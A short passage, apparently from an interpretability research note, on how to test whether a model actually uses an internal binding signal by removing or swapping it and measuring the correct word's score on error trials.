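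The binding results don't show whether the model uses the signal, whether the signal is a copy that the model doesn't use, or whether its direction matters only when pushed hard. Removing or swapping the signal at its normal strength would help to tell these apart, but on error trials the researcher needs to measure the score for the correct word, not just the final answer. The model may use the signal for the correct word and still choose another word that has more support. Removing the signal would then lower the correct word's score without changing the answer.
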